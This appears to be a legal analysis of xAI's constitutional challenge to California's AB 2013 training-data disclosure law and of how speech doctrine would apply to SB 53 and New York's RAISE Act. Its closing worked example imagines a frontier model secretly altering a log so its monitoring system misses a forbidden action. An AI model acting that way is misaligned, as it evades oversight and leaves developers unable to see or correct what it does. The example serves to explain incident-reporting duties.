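xAI asked for strict scrutiny. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it argued that AB 2013 dictates the content of its speech and also discriminates by viewpoint. As evidence of discrimination it cited the exemptions for security, aircraft and defence systems, and a legislative analysis that spoke of identifying and mitigating bias. xAI's theory was that a state can influence what a model says by forcing its developer to reveal what went into it.

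The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces long passages of Bernal's order, in which he first considered whether the speech was commercial. He relied on Ninth Circuit rulings that a compelled disclosure can be commercial even if it doesn't propose a transaction, as long as it informs the parties to an actual or potential one. He reasoned that the summaries met that standard because people could use them to decide whether to choose a model, or rely on its answers, over the alternatives.

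Bernal also rejected the viewpoint argument. xAI had quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but he noted that it came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and not from a legislator or the statute. He saw nothing in the text to suggest that California was trying to change models' output. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, also considers the argument about exemptions weak and observes that the act does not require developers to report on bias. xAI has a partial answer in the Senate's own analysis, which said the documentation would help to "identify and mitigate biases". But xAI needs more than a legislative analysis, since the Ninth Circuit refused in *X Corp. v. Bonta* to strike down a statute because of its authors' motives.

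xAI also relied on *X Corp. v. Bonta* for its claim to strict scrutiny. Bernal found that case distinguishable, as Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit known as LASST, notes in its brief for California. His comments on politics explain the difference. AB 587 had made platforms take positions on political disputes, but Bernal saw "nothing political" in a consumer's wish to know whether a model had trained on certain medical or scientific data. He accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but he thought consumers were entitled to choose on that basis.

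This distinction holds for most of the twelve items that a summary must cover, but it is less secure for two that xAI emphasizes on appeal, which are how the datasets further the system's intended purpose and the purpose of any cleaning or modification. Both require developers to give reasons, and the court in *X Corp. v. Bonta* treated a company's reasons for its policies as different in kind from the policies themselves. LASST replies that why developers clean data and what their systems are for are uncontroversial. That is true when a developer deletes duplicate entries, but one that filters out extremist or partisan text would have to explain a more contentious choice. If a court objected only to these two items, it could consider blocking them and leaving the other ten in force.

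### Why he applied the Central Hudson test

Bernal then chose the Central Hudson test for commercial speech over the less strict Zauderer test. He said he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy Zauderer. He declined to use that test because the Supreme Court has made only limited use of it outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 does not correct any advertisement.

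This part of the order is hard to reconcile with Ninth Circuit precedent. In the Berkeley phone case, the court held that the Zauderer test also covers disclosures with purposes other than preventing deception, and it repeated this in the San Francisco sugary drinks case. Even the narrower approach in the glyphosate case allows the Zauderer test for disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and Bernal was inclined to think these were. California can still ask the Ninth Circuit to apply the test, because a party defending a ruling on appeal may rely on arguments that the trial judge rejected.

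xAI argued that AB 2013 would fail this test too, because customers care how well a model performs, which it reports in its model cards, and that only competitors have the expertise to use details about datasets. It added that the law covers every model released since 2022, including ones that consumers no longer regularly use.

Bernal thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought evidence might later show that the summaries were of little use for important decisions, or that California could achieve its goal with a narrower law. He left open whether the state had an interest beyond transparency for its own sake. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it was likely to win.

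If the record was too thin to tell whether AB 2013 passes the Central Hudson test, xAI can argue that this should have counted against California, which bears the burden of justifying its law under that test. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the party with the burden at trial also bears it at the preliminary-injunction stage. The state's best reply is that the Ninth Circuit relied mainly on common sense when it found that Oregon's drug-price reports would help buyers.

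### When publishing a trade secret is a taking

California and federal law protect information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. xAI claims this protection for the sources and size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning and refining them. A rival that learned the sources could acquire the same data. A novel combination of public sources can also be a trade secret. To show that it guards these details, xAI pointed to its employees' confidentiality agreements, limits on who can see each dataset and for how long, and simulated security breaches.

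The leading case on government disclosure of trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Companies had to give the US Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register a pesticide. Federal law let the agency use one company's data to assess a competitor's application and disclose some of the data to the public. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property. The outcome then depended mainly on whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of confidentiality when it submitted the data, which varied with the date of submission.

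| When Monsanto submitted the data | What federal law said at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Explicit guarantee for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and disclose data | No |

From October 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in return for registration. It could not get an injunction even for the middle period, because it could sue the federal government for compensation. A company that wants to stop a disclosure law on this ground must therefore usually show that it has no adequate way to obtain compensation, and xAI says California provides none.

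The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of New England, gave trade secrets more protection in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and officials could publish the lists if that could reduce health risks. The court found an unconstitutional taking, even though tobacco was heavily regulated. According to the lead opinion, the economic impact was potentially "tremendous" because the lists would make a brand much easier to copy, and a state that destroys valuable secrets should have to show more than a possible benefit. The opinion also declined to treat permission to sell cigarettes as a benefit given in exchange for the companies' secrets, as registration had been for Monsanto. Under that approach, advance notice of a disclosure rule may not be enough to defeat a takings claim.

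xAI uses both cases. Its broader argument is that AB 2013 is automatically a taking (a "per se" taking), as a physical seizure of land would be, because secrecy is the essence of the property and publication ends it. The Ninth Circuit rejected that approach to trade secrets in the Oregon drug-price case, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*. In March 2026, xAI urged the Supreme Court to review that decision in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). It argued that *Monsanto* had in effect applied a per se rule, since the owner's expectations alone decided the case. This reading is strained, because under a per se rule Monsanto would have had a claim for its data from all three periods.

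The narrower argument relies on the *Penn Central* factors, of which xAI considers the owner's expectations the most important for trade secrets. xAI began developing its models in the spring of 2023, before lawmakers introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and says it had expected trade-secret law to protect its datasets. Sokhansanj agrees that the law's reach back to 2022 could strengthen the claim. California replied in the trial court that a developer of such a novel technology should have expected more regulation. *Monsanto* offers some support for that reply, because the Supreme Court thought that a pesticide company should have foreseen disclosure even before Congress addressed it. But pesticides had long been regulated, while generative AI was barely regulated in 2023.

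xAI's argument becomes weaker with each new model. It released Grok-3 and Grok-4 in 2025, after the governor had signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Any data it acquired after that date resemble the data Monsanto submitted when it already knew the rules. xAI could answer, using *Reilly*, that California gives it nothing in return for the disclosure except permission to keep offering a lawful product. LawAI, a research institute, notes on the other side that a state's power to regulate its market can in some circumstances include making disclosure of trade secrets a condition of entry.

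### Why the trade-secret claim failed at this stage

Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could be trade secrets. He rejected xAI's trade-secret claim because the company had presented it in a "generalized, abstract" way, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

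xAI's motion shows what he meant. To explain why a source can be valuable, it describes a developer that trains a model on legal documents from the website Justia or the Government Publishing Office while others use the courts' own sites. It does not say that xAI did this. A company can't publish a secret in order to protect it, but it can show the secret to a judge under seal. It must then prove that a "high-level summary" would reveal it.

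The summaries that developers have posted make that difficult to prove. OpenAI's covers its systems together and divides the data into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI's summary also lists broad categories, including public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. xAI included the summary in the safety framework it published at the end of December 2025, calling it a precaution that reveals no trade secrets. Sokhansanj describes the summaries posted by OpenAI and Anthropic as high-level and general, particularly OpenAI's.

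If California accepts summaries this general, xAI can comply without losing anything valuable. Sokhansanj argues that xAI would then probably have to show that compliance would expose its secrets in a way that it did not expose its competitors' secrets. xAI responds that California might reject its summary and demand more. The state has not publicly done so, so the takings claim depends on a future demand.

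The generality of the summaries also creates a problem for California, which needs them to be detailed enough to be useful but too general to reveal a secret. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. She might learn from a summary which sources to check and when xAI collected the data, but the act does not expressly require a searchable list of works. The less detail the act requires, the harder it is for the state to prove that the law directly helps consumers.

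SB 53 and the RAISE Act are less exposed to a takings claim because they allow redactions and keep some reports confidential. Sokhansanj calls these provisions in SB 53 a "safety valve". A developer also can't easily claim surprise about a document it wrote after the law passed. It might still have a claim if the state insisted on publishing a passage the developer had redacted, or if officials shared a confidential report and the secret became public, but it would need evidence about that particular secret.

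### The vagueness claim

A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people can't tell what it requires or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. xAI complained that AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and does not limit a summary to the twelve listed items, so a developer can't know whether to write 100 words or 100 pages. Bernal found the list precise enough for now and remarked that xAI had easily used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint. He left for a fuller record a question about the act's references to both data used to train a system and data used to develop it. xAI says the second group is much larger.

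The vagueness claim is in tension with the takings claim. If nobody can tell how much detail the act requires, it is hard to prove that it requires developers to disclose a trade secret. xAI replies that the uncertainty pushes developers to disclose more than they must.

### The arguments on appeal

The main dispute on appeal is over the definition of commercial speech. xAI says it covers only speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction". LASST accuses xAI of quoting selectively, because the Supreme Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually" defined this way. But LASST also quotes selectively. The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's price-reporting requirement because the reports conveyed "product-specific economic information", and LASST leaves out "economic" when it applies the phrase to AB 2013. The omission could matter, because the number of data points is less obviously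 economic information than whether a developer bought or licensed its data, which plainly qualifies.

xAI also tries to distinguish the Oregon law on the ground that drug companies report to an agency while AI developers must address the public. LASST answers that Oregon's agency publishes most of what it receives. xAI would do better to argue that a price is a term of sale and a training dataset is not.

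Another argument against treating the summaries as commercial speech is that xAI has no economic motive to publish them and would rather not. LASST responds that the same reasoning would apply to food companies, which would rather not list saturated fat, and tobacco sellers, which would rather not mention disease. The Ninth Circuit counted the lack of an economic motive against California in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In the Oregon case, however, it said that courts commonly treat disclosures about a specific product as commercial even when they harm the seller's interests.

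xAI's most serious objection is that this approach has no limit. In its Supreme Court brief, it argues that if useful information about a product is always commercial speech, a state could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI. A question from the bench does not reveal how a judge will vote, but the panel will need an answer if it writes a broad opinion. One possible limit is that the information must be factual and describe the product itself, which would include the composition of a training dataset and exclude bankers' hours.

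California told the court that AB 2013 concerns "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state describes the summaries as factual statements that help people compare systems and judge where their biases or limitations might come from. It also argues that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. The point about bias carries some risk for the state, because relying on political bias, rather than on a quality problem such as a gap in medical data, would bring the case closer to *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

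The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports California on the First Amendment claim. It argues for relaxed review and says that AB 2013 does not appear to place an undue burden on xAI's speech. In its statement *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, it says governments should have "substantial leeway" to pass transparency laws. The Institute also wants people to make informed decisions as citizens. That is a good reason for transparency but a weaker reason to treat the speech as commercial, because a citizen who wants to understand AI may not plan to use the product.

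LASST filed its brief with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups. It asks the court to apply the *Zauderer* test and compares the summaries to ingredient labels. It says interested users include parents who worry that a chatbot was trained on sexual images of children, artists who want to know whether developers pay for their work, and companies concerned about legal liability. LASST points out that xAI itself compared training data to ingredients at the February hearing, while arguing about trade secrets. The comparison helps California because a food label lists ingredients without giving the recipe, but it also helps xAI a little because Massachusetts lost in *Reilly* over a list of ingredients.

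The Center for AI and Digital Policy and a group of AI researchers filed another brief. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argue that nobody can properly assess a generative model without basic information about its training data, which may contain personal information, illegal material or the answers to tests used to measure the model's performance. The Center also says that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency outsiders can't check whether developers have removed it. These are important public interests, but a summary as general as those posted so far might not show whether a developer had removed such data.

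In its September reply, xAI argued that rivals could learn what data to collect from even a partial account of its sources. This is xAI's best response to the claim that a high-level summary is harmless, but it is a prediction, and xAI has already published a partial account that it says revealed no secrets.

The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling came after the written briefs and nine days before the hearing. It left Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting in force, which helps California because a summary of training data also contains facts about the company's own operations. xAI can cite the court's decision to block Scope 3 reporting, but that reporting requires a company to estimate what others have done, while a developer should know where it got its training data.

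### What each outcome would mean for other disclosure laws

The panel could affirm Bernal's order narrowly, because xAI's evidence was too general, without settling much law. It could assume that the Central Hudson test applies and find that xAI had not yet shown a likelihood of success. The case would then return to Bernal, and xAI could still win with better evidence. Other disclosure laws would stay in force, but states would need to show that the information is useful. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that even Central Hudson, an intermediate test, would give companies a stronger basis for suing than the lenient test California prefers. The decision would have little effect on other laws if the panel did not publish it as precedent.

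A broad affirmance would hold that facts about how a company built an AI product are commercial speech and that the Zauderer test applies. States in the Ninth Circuit would then have a good chance of defending laws that require developers to disclose other facts about their products, such as the computing power used in training. The ruling would help less with a law that requires a company to predict dangers or defend its decisions, because a court could accept LASST's whole argument about ingredient labels and still find that a risk assessment is not purely factual.

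The effect of a reversal would depend on the reason for it. If the panel held that the summaries were not commercial speech and applied strict scrutiny, few compelled reports about AI would be safe, since a list of data sources is among the most factual disclosures a state could request. If it applied the Central Hudson test and found California's evidence inadequate, legislatures could respond with better evidence or require fewer disclosures. A ruling for xAI on trade secrets would mainly threaten laws that, like AB 2013, do not provide for redactions. If the panel found the law vague, the legislature could respond by defining its terms. Transformer also considers the trade-secret and vagueness claims less dangerous to other transparency laws than the speech claim.

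The panel is more likely to affirm than to reverse based on strict scrutiny. The Oregon and climate rulings both treated factual company reports as commercial speech, and the panel can't overrule them. Two of the law's supporters told Transformer in July that they expected California to win, although Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation compared the case to a low-probability risk with very serious consequences. The Supreme Court could change these odds if it took up PhRMA's petition and narrowed the definition of commercial speech, as xAI has asked. LASST argues that California should win even then, because the Ninth Circuit's older rulings on phones and sugary drinks independently support the law.

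## How the speech tests apply to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

xAI's suit concerns a list of facts about training data. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require facts, but they go further and make developers describe how they judge and manage the dangers of their own models. The suit challenges neither act. Even so, Transformer names both among the laws that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger, and Sokhansanj thinks the company's narrow definition of commercial speech would call both into question.

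Courts would apply different precedents to the two acts. A challenge to SB 53 would normally begin in federal court in California, and a challenge to the RAISE Act in federal court in New York. The Ninth Circuit's rulings on company reports bind federal judges in California, while in New York the Second Circuit applies the lenient Zauderer test to factual business disclosures generally. Judges could therefore apply strict scrutiny to a sentence in a developer's report in California and the Zauderer test to the same sentence in New York.

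The table shows how courts would likely treat each duty. The tests listed are predictions, and those for the Ninth Circuit assume that its ruling in the case between xAI and California, whichever side wins, doesn't change the definition of commercial speech.

| Duty | Fact or judgment | Who receives it | Link to a sale | Likely test | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Facts about practices that rest on judgments of danger | The public | Moderate | California: Central Hudson or strict scrutiny. New York: Zauderer or Central Hudson | Thresholds for dangerous capabilities |
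| Report on a new model: basic items | Fact | The public | Close | Zauderer or Central Hudson | Models given away for research |
| Report on a new model: risk summaries | Mostly judgment | The public | Moderate | California: strict scrutiny. New York: unclear | Results of the assessments |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Mostly judgment | The state | None | California: probably strict scrutiny. New York: unclear | No product and no customer |
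| Safety incident reports | Mostly fact | The state | Weak or none | California: unclear. New York: probably Zauderer | Reasons the event qualifies |
| Ban on false statements | Both | Anyone the developer addresses | Varies | No protection for misleading sales claims; a demanding test for public debate | Sincere but unreasonable opinions |

### The safety framework

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. Implementing the framework is conduct, so California could argue that the document is incidental to a rule about managing risk. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument about the Design Code's risk reports, so the state would probably have to defend the publication requirement as compelled speech.

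Much of a framework is factual. California asks how the developer "approaches" ten topics, and the developer can address several of them by describing what it does: which outside assessors it uses, how it responds to incidents, and who inside the company makes sure staff follow the plan. *X Corp. v. Bonta* helps the state because the court accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. A hospital or bank choosing a model has reason to care how the developer handles failures.

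SB 53's requirement to disclose risk thresholds is harder to defend. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The statute lets the developer choose the thresholds, but choosing one means taking a view on how much danger is too much. It is unclear whether a developer could report that it uses none. If it couldn't, SB 53 would compel more than AB 587 did, since AB 587 let a platform report that it had no definition of extremism.

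The duty to publish "a justification" for any material change to the framework is also vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because *X Corp. v. Bonta* treats a company's reasons differently from its policies. A developer that relaxed a safeguard because a competitor had released a similar model without one would have to defend a contentious decision in public. California could cite the ruling upholding Oregon's drug-price law, but that law required explanations about a term of sale.

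New York's stricter wording, in the text published by the New York State Senate, uses "handles", which refers to what a company does and so is slightly more factual than "approaches". But it also adds "in detail", which makes the burden heavier, and the act doesn't define how much detail is enough. A developer could complain that it must guess, and that it risks a penalty if its document isn't "compliant".

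Both states also penalize a large developer that doesn't follow its own framework. The state can defend this as a rule about conduct, comparable to holding a company to its privacy policy. A challenger would answer that the penalty also changes what companies write, because it gives a firm that might have voluntarily published an ambitious plan a reason to promise less. This effect harms both speech and the laws' purpose, though a legislature could remove it by dropping the penalty and keeping the duty to publish.

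In California the result could go either way. The climate case is the closest precedent against the state, because SB 261 also required companies to describe risks and what they were doing about them. The state's best argument for distinguishing that case is that a safety framework describes how a company controls its own product, while SB 261 required companies to describe how the climate, lawmakers and courts might affect their business. In New York the state has the stronger argument, particularly if other judges follow the one who dismissed X's suit over content-moderation reports.

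### The report on a new model

The basic items in the transparency report, such as the release date and the supported languages, are the part of either act most likely to survive a First Amendment challenge. Developers put most of this information in their advertising or terms of service, and buyers need it. The statement of intended uses describes a purpose, but companies rarely consider their product's purpose controversial.

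The acts are hardest to defend when applied to models that nobody sells. Both require the report when a developer makes a model "available to a third party", whether or not anyone pays. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI, but SB 53 has no such exemption. A non-profit developer could bring an as-applied challenge, although few non-profits can afford to train a model above the computing threshold.

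Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and "the results of those assessments". "Results" could mean only test findings, such as a model's score of 60% on a test of laboratory skills, which is a fact about a product. It could also include the developer's conclusions, such as that the model is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, which is a prediction experts could dispute. Under the first reading, a court could treat the summaries much like the emissions reports that survived in the climate case. Under the second, the summaries would look more like the climate-risk reports that didn't.

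SB 53 is only partly comparable to the compelled cancer warning for glyphosate, which contradicted the sellers' own message. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to call its model dangerous, and a developer that believes its model is safe may write that. This improves the state's position under the Zauderer test. It helps less under *X Corp. v. Bonta*, where the court found that the law compelled opinions even though platforms could also express their own views.

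The summaries must also cover the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the "other steps taken" under the developer's framework. These two requirements are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge because the first, and most of the second, concern facts that the developer can check in its records. A court could leave them in force even if it blocked the requirement to disclose assessment results.

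### Do reports that only a regulator sees receive less scrutiny?

The remaining reports go to a state office and are exempt from public-records requests. California must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". Legal authority is divided on whether such reports face a less demanding speech test.

The precedent that favors developers comes largely from cases about donors, such as *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's confidential collection of donor lists. The Court addressed donor information again in April 2026, in a case about a New Jersey subpoena. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch as saying that demands for donor information chill protected rights even when they "contemplate disclosure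 only to government officials". The Court also observed that hackers or leaks can expose information a government means to keep secret, according to Ropes & Gray's *Supreme Court Reinforces Donor Privacy Protections Permitting Immediate Federal Court Challenge* (2026).

The donor cases protect freedom of association. People may stop supporting an unpopular group if officials can learn their names, even if the officials promise confidentiality. A summary of a model's risks doesn't identify any supporters, so applying these cases to technical reports would extend them. The worry about leaks still readily applies to a document that describes how a model might be misused.

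States can rely on a different group of rulings. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit upheld a requirement that investment managers report their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and compared it to the many disclosures that a government needs for its essential operations. The Second Circuit made a similar point in *Sorrell*, the case about mercury labels, when it included toxic release reporting among its examples of routine disclosure laws. Companies also routinely file tax returns and accident reports, and no one expects the state to satisfy strict scrutiny to require them.

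The better view is that the First Amendment still applies to a confidential report, but that a state can justify requiring one more easily because it burdens speech less. In the Ninth Circuit, however, confidentiality also has a disadvantage for the state, because a report that customers and investors don't read is hard to classify as commercial speech. The court has applied strict scrutiny to every compelled company report it found non-commercial.

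The internal-use summaries show this problem most clearly. They concern models that a developer may never have offered to anyone, so they have no link to a transaction. They also require judgments. The state's main textual defence is that the developer must summarize "any assessment" it has made, which suggests that it only has to report existing work, not form an opinion for the state. But the developer's framework must explain how it assesses risks from internal use, and the developer must follow that framework, so in practice it can hardly avoid making assessments.

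The duty might survive strict scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is about as compelling an interest as a state can have. Earlier disclosure laws failed because the state had alternatives, such as making its own estimates or informing the public itself, but California can't do either for a model it doesn't know exists. Its difficulty would be proving that the risk is real and that the summaries help officials reduce it. A court that found the evidence speculative could still strike the duty down.

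The case for upholding incident-reporting requirements is stronger under any of the speech tests. The reports are short, and they describe what the developer has observed, which others are unlikely to know. Three of the four triggers require actual harm. Developers must exercise judgment mainly under the remaining one, which covers a model that deceives its developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

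### The ban on false statements

Unlike the acts' other duties, which compel speech, the ban on false or misleading statements restricts it. The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and a large developer's statements about following its own framework. Both acts exempt only a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

The ban on false or misleading statements is likely constitutional when it applies to what a developer tells customers. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so a state may punish a company that falsely advertises that independent experts tested its model. The same reasoning probably covers false claims in a framework if the framework is commercial speech. Even if it isn't, a state has a strong interest in the accuracy of documents it lawfully requires.

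But neither act limits the ban to sales or required documents, so it also covers a chief executive's newspaper essay on whether AI threatens humanity, or a company's testimony against a bill. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours and refused to treat false statements as a category of unprotected speech. A state would have to meet a much harder test to punish a company for what it says in public debate than for what it says in an advertisement.

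The word "and" in the exemption makes this problem worse because it requires a statement to be both sincere and reasonable. The text would therefore allow a penalty for an honest opinion that a court considered unreasonable. Because the future dangers of AI are so uncertain, that gives officials considerable discretion. However, the ban applies equally to developers who exaggerate the risk and developers who play it down, which is evidence against viewpoint discrimination.

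A facial challenge would probably fail because the ban has many valid applications to deceptive marketing and false compliance claims. A company facing a penalty for an essay or a speech would have a good chance of winning an as-applied challenge. A court could also avoid the conflict with the First Amendment by interpreting the ban to cover only false factual claims and opinions the speaker doesn't hold.

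### Is "catastrophic risk" a contested idea chosen by the state?

A challenger's strongest argument against both acts starts with the term "catastrophic risk". The legislatures decided what counts as catastrophic, setting a casualty threshold and listing the kinds of incident that qualify, including a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Experts disagree about how likely such an evasion is to kill people on that scale. California's legislature found only that "there is concern" that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks.

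On this argument, a developer must sort its practices under a heading it might never have chosen, then tell the public how far its models fall under that heading. *X Corp. v. Bonta* supports the objection to describing a company's policies in the state's language. The glyphosate ruling supports the claim that scientific disagreement makes a disclosure controversial, and the climate ruling supports the objection to compelled predictions. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures not to make businesses adopt the government's framing of contested issues, and a challenger would argue that California and New York both did so.

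The challenger could also draw on the Design Code case to argue that the state is encouraging companies to suppress protected speech. A language model gives "expert-level assistance" with a weapon by producing text, and a developer reduces the risk by making the model refuse. But the definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, neither act prescribes a particular mitigation, and a developer that changes its own model isn't censoring what other people post. It is also unsettled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output at all.

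The states reply that developers write their own frameworks. Neither act requires a company to agree that catastrophic risk is likely. A company could publish a framework that calls such risks remote, as long as the framework covers the ten topics and the company's statement is honest and reasonable. The clinics in *NIFLA*, by contrast, had to deliver a message written by the state.

The states can also argue that they took the idea of publishing frameworks from the industry, since the major developers, including xAI, had published theirs before SB 53 took effect. A practice that companies adopted voluntarily is unlikely to be very burdensome, and the companies can't easily claim that the government invented the subject.

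That point also helps the challenger, who can propose voluntary disclosure as an alternative, as the Ninth Circuit did in the climate case. The states would answer with their legislatures' finding that voluntary publication was inadequate. They would need more evidence than a sentence in the statute, such as a comparison of what different developers published before and after the law.

The right to redact helps the states more against a takings claim than against a speech claim, because a developer may not redact an opinion just to avoid expressing it.

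The challenger is right that informed people disagree about the probability of harm, so the term is contested in the same sense as the glyphosate warning, which failed for that reason. If the speech is commercial, the state would then lose the Zauderer test but could still defend the law under Central Hudson. To get strict scrutiny, a developer must also show that its statements are too remote from any transaction to be commercial speech. This is easier for risks from internal use than for risks from a model on sale, where a safety assessment resembles other information about a product hazard.

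### What limits a state's demands for more documents

A required report may prompt officials to ask the developer for more information. Neither act has its own procedure for demanding documents, so an attorney general would use general investigative powers. One document the attorney general would likely seek is the unredacted framework, which a developer must keep for five years. Under the RAISE Act, the state office may consider new reporting rules on "post-critical safety incident information", which would raise the same speech questions as the act itself.

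A regulator's ordinary demand for information is hard to challenge. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed a federal agency to make companies report how they were complying with an order. The Court said such demands are valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A request for the server logs from a reported incident should meet that standard.

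Officials have less freedom to demand information when they do so to punish speech. In November 2023, the media watchdog Media Matters reported that advertisements on X had appeared beside antisemitic posts. Four days later, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation, called the group a "radical anti-free speech organization", and demanded records of its funding, internal operations and communications about Elon Musk's purchase of X. Media Matters sued, and a trial judge blocked the demand.

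The D.C. Circuit upheld that order in *Media Matters v. Paxton* on May 30, 2025. Paxton argued that there was nothing to challenge yet, because the demand had no force until a Texas court enforced it. Judge Harry Edwards answered that retaliation was itself a present harm, and Media Matters had evidence that its reporters were already censoring themselves. Judge Karen Henderson agreed with the result but didn't think the chilling effect was enough to show harm, according to Courthouse News.

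The ruling also affects where a developer can sue. The court held that Paxton could be sued in Washington because he had targeted an organization based there and sent the demand there by courier and process server. A developer outside California or New York might try to challenge a retaliatory demand in its home court, rather than in a court whose precedents the state would prefer.

The facts were unusually favourable to Media Matters, since Paxton never disputed that the investigation was retaliatory. The Federal Trade Commission did dispute retaliation in a second case, after it sent the same group a demand that included its studies of digital advertising and "all data sets and code" needed to replicate them (D.C. Circuit, 2025). A trial judge blocked that demand too, and a divided appeals panel left the order in place. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, called the evidence of retaliation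 "sparse", according to *Appeals Court Backs Media Matters in FTC Subpoena Fight* in Today's General Counsel.

A developer could use these cases if it had campaigned against a state's AI bill and then received a sweeping demand. It would need evidence that its speech had caused the demand, such as hostile public statements by the official who made it or the lack of any other reason to investigate. Its claim would be weak if the request was narrow and followed a safety incident.

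The New Jersey subpoena case established that some subpoena recipients can sue in federal court immediately, even without proof of retaliation. In 2023, the state's attorney general demanded 28 categories of documents from First Choice, a religious non-profit that runs pregnancy centres and opposes abortion. The demand covered the names, addresses, telephone numbers and employers of most of its donors. The lower courts dismissed First Choice's suit because no state court had yet ordered it to comply.

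On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the dismissal in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* and returned the case to the Third Circuit. Ropes & Gray quotes the Court's reasoning that the subpoena burdened First Choice "when it is made and for as long as it remains outstanding". The Court decided only that the suit could proceed, so First Choice must still show that the subpoena is unlawful. Angelus News quotes Gorsuch as writing, "We are not asked to decide the merits".

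In *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026), DLA Piper expects federal courts to review broad demands earlier if those demands affect associational rights. It is less clear how much *First Choice* helps an AI company. In *Twitter v. Paxton* (2022), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a challenge to Texas's demand for the platform's moderation documents, partly because Texas couldn't enforce the demand without going to court. The Supreme Court has now rejected that reasoning for donor lists. A developer could argue that the Ninth Circuit's decision is no longer good law, but it would have to explain how a demand for test results burdens its rights the way a demand for donors' names does.

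### A worked example: one incident, two states

Suppose in April 2027 a large developer is using an unreleased frontier model to write its own software. On a Monday, an engineer finds that the model has altered a log so that the monitoring system would miss an action the company had forbidden. The model was not being tested at the time, and nobody has been harmed. By Wednesday, the safety team concludes that the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company operates the model in both states and must report to each.

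New York's 72-hour reporting deadline under the RAISE Act may run from Monday if the engineer already knew enough that day to trigger it. California's SB 53 allows 15 days. In either state, the company can argue that its report isn't commercial speech because the model has no customers.

The report must first give the date of the incident and state whether it involved internal use. Both are facts, and no policy dispute depends on them. New York should have little trouble defending these requirements, since the Second Circuit treats comparable reports of toxic releases as routine. In California, a judge might apply strict scrutiny because there is no transaction, but reporting two short facts confidentially is a very light burden, and the state has no other way to learn them.

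The company must also give "a short and plain statement" of what happened. For example, it can write that the model changed a log file and that the monitoring system then failed to record an action. It doesn't have to speculate about the model's motives. This too is a factual account of events inside the company, and it should survive for the same reasons.

The company must also give "the reasons the incident qualifies", and this requirement is the most vulnerable to challenge. An event qualifies only if the model used "deceptive techniques" and in doing so showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Some researchers would call the behaviour deception, while others might see a software error or a side effect of training. The company must still apply the state's terms to this ambiguous event, and X could have made the same complaint about extremism.

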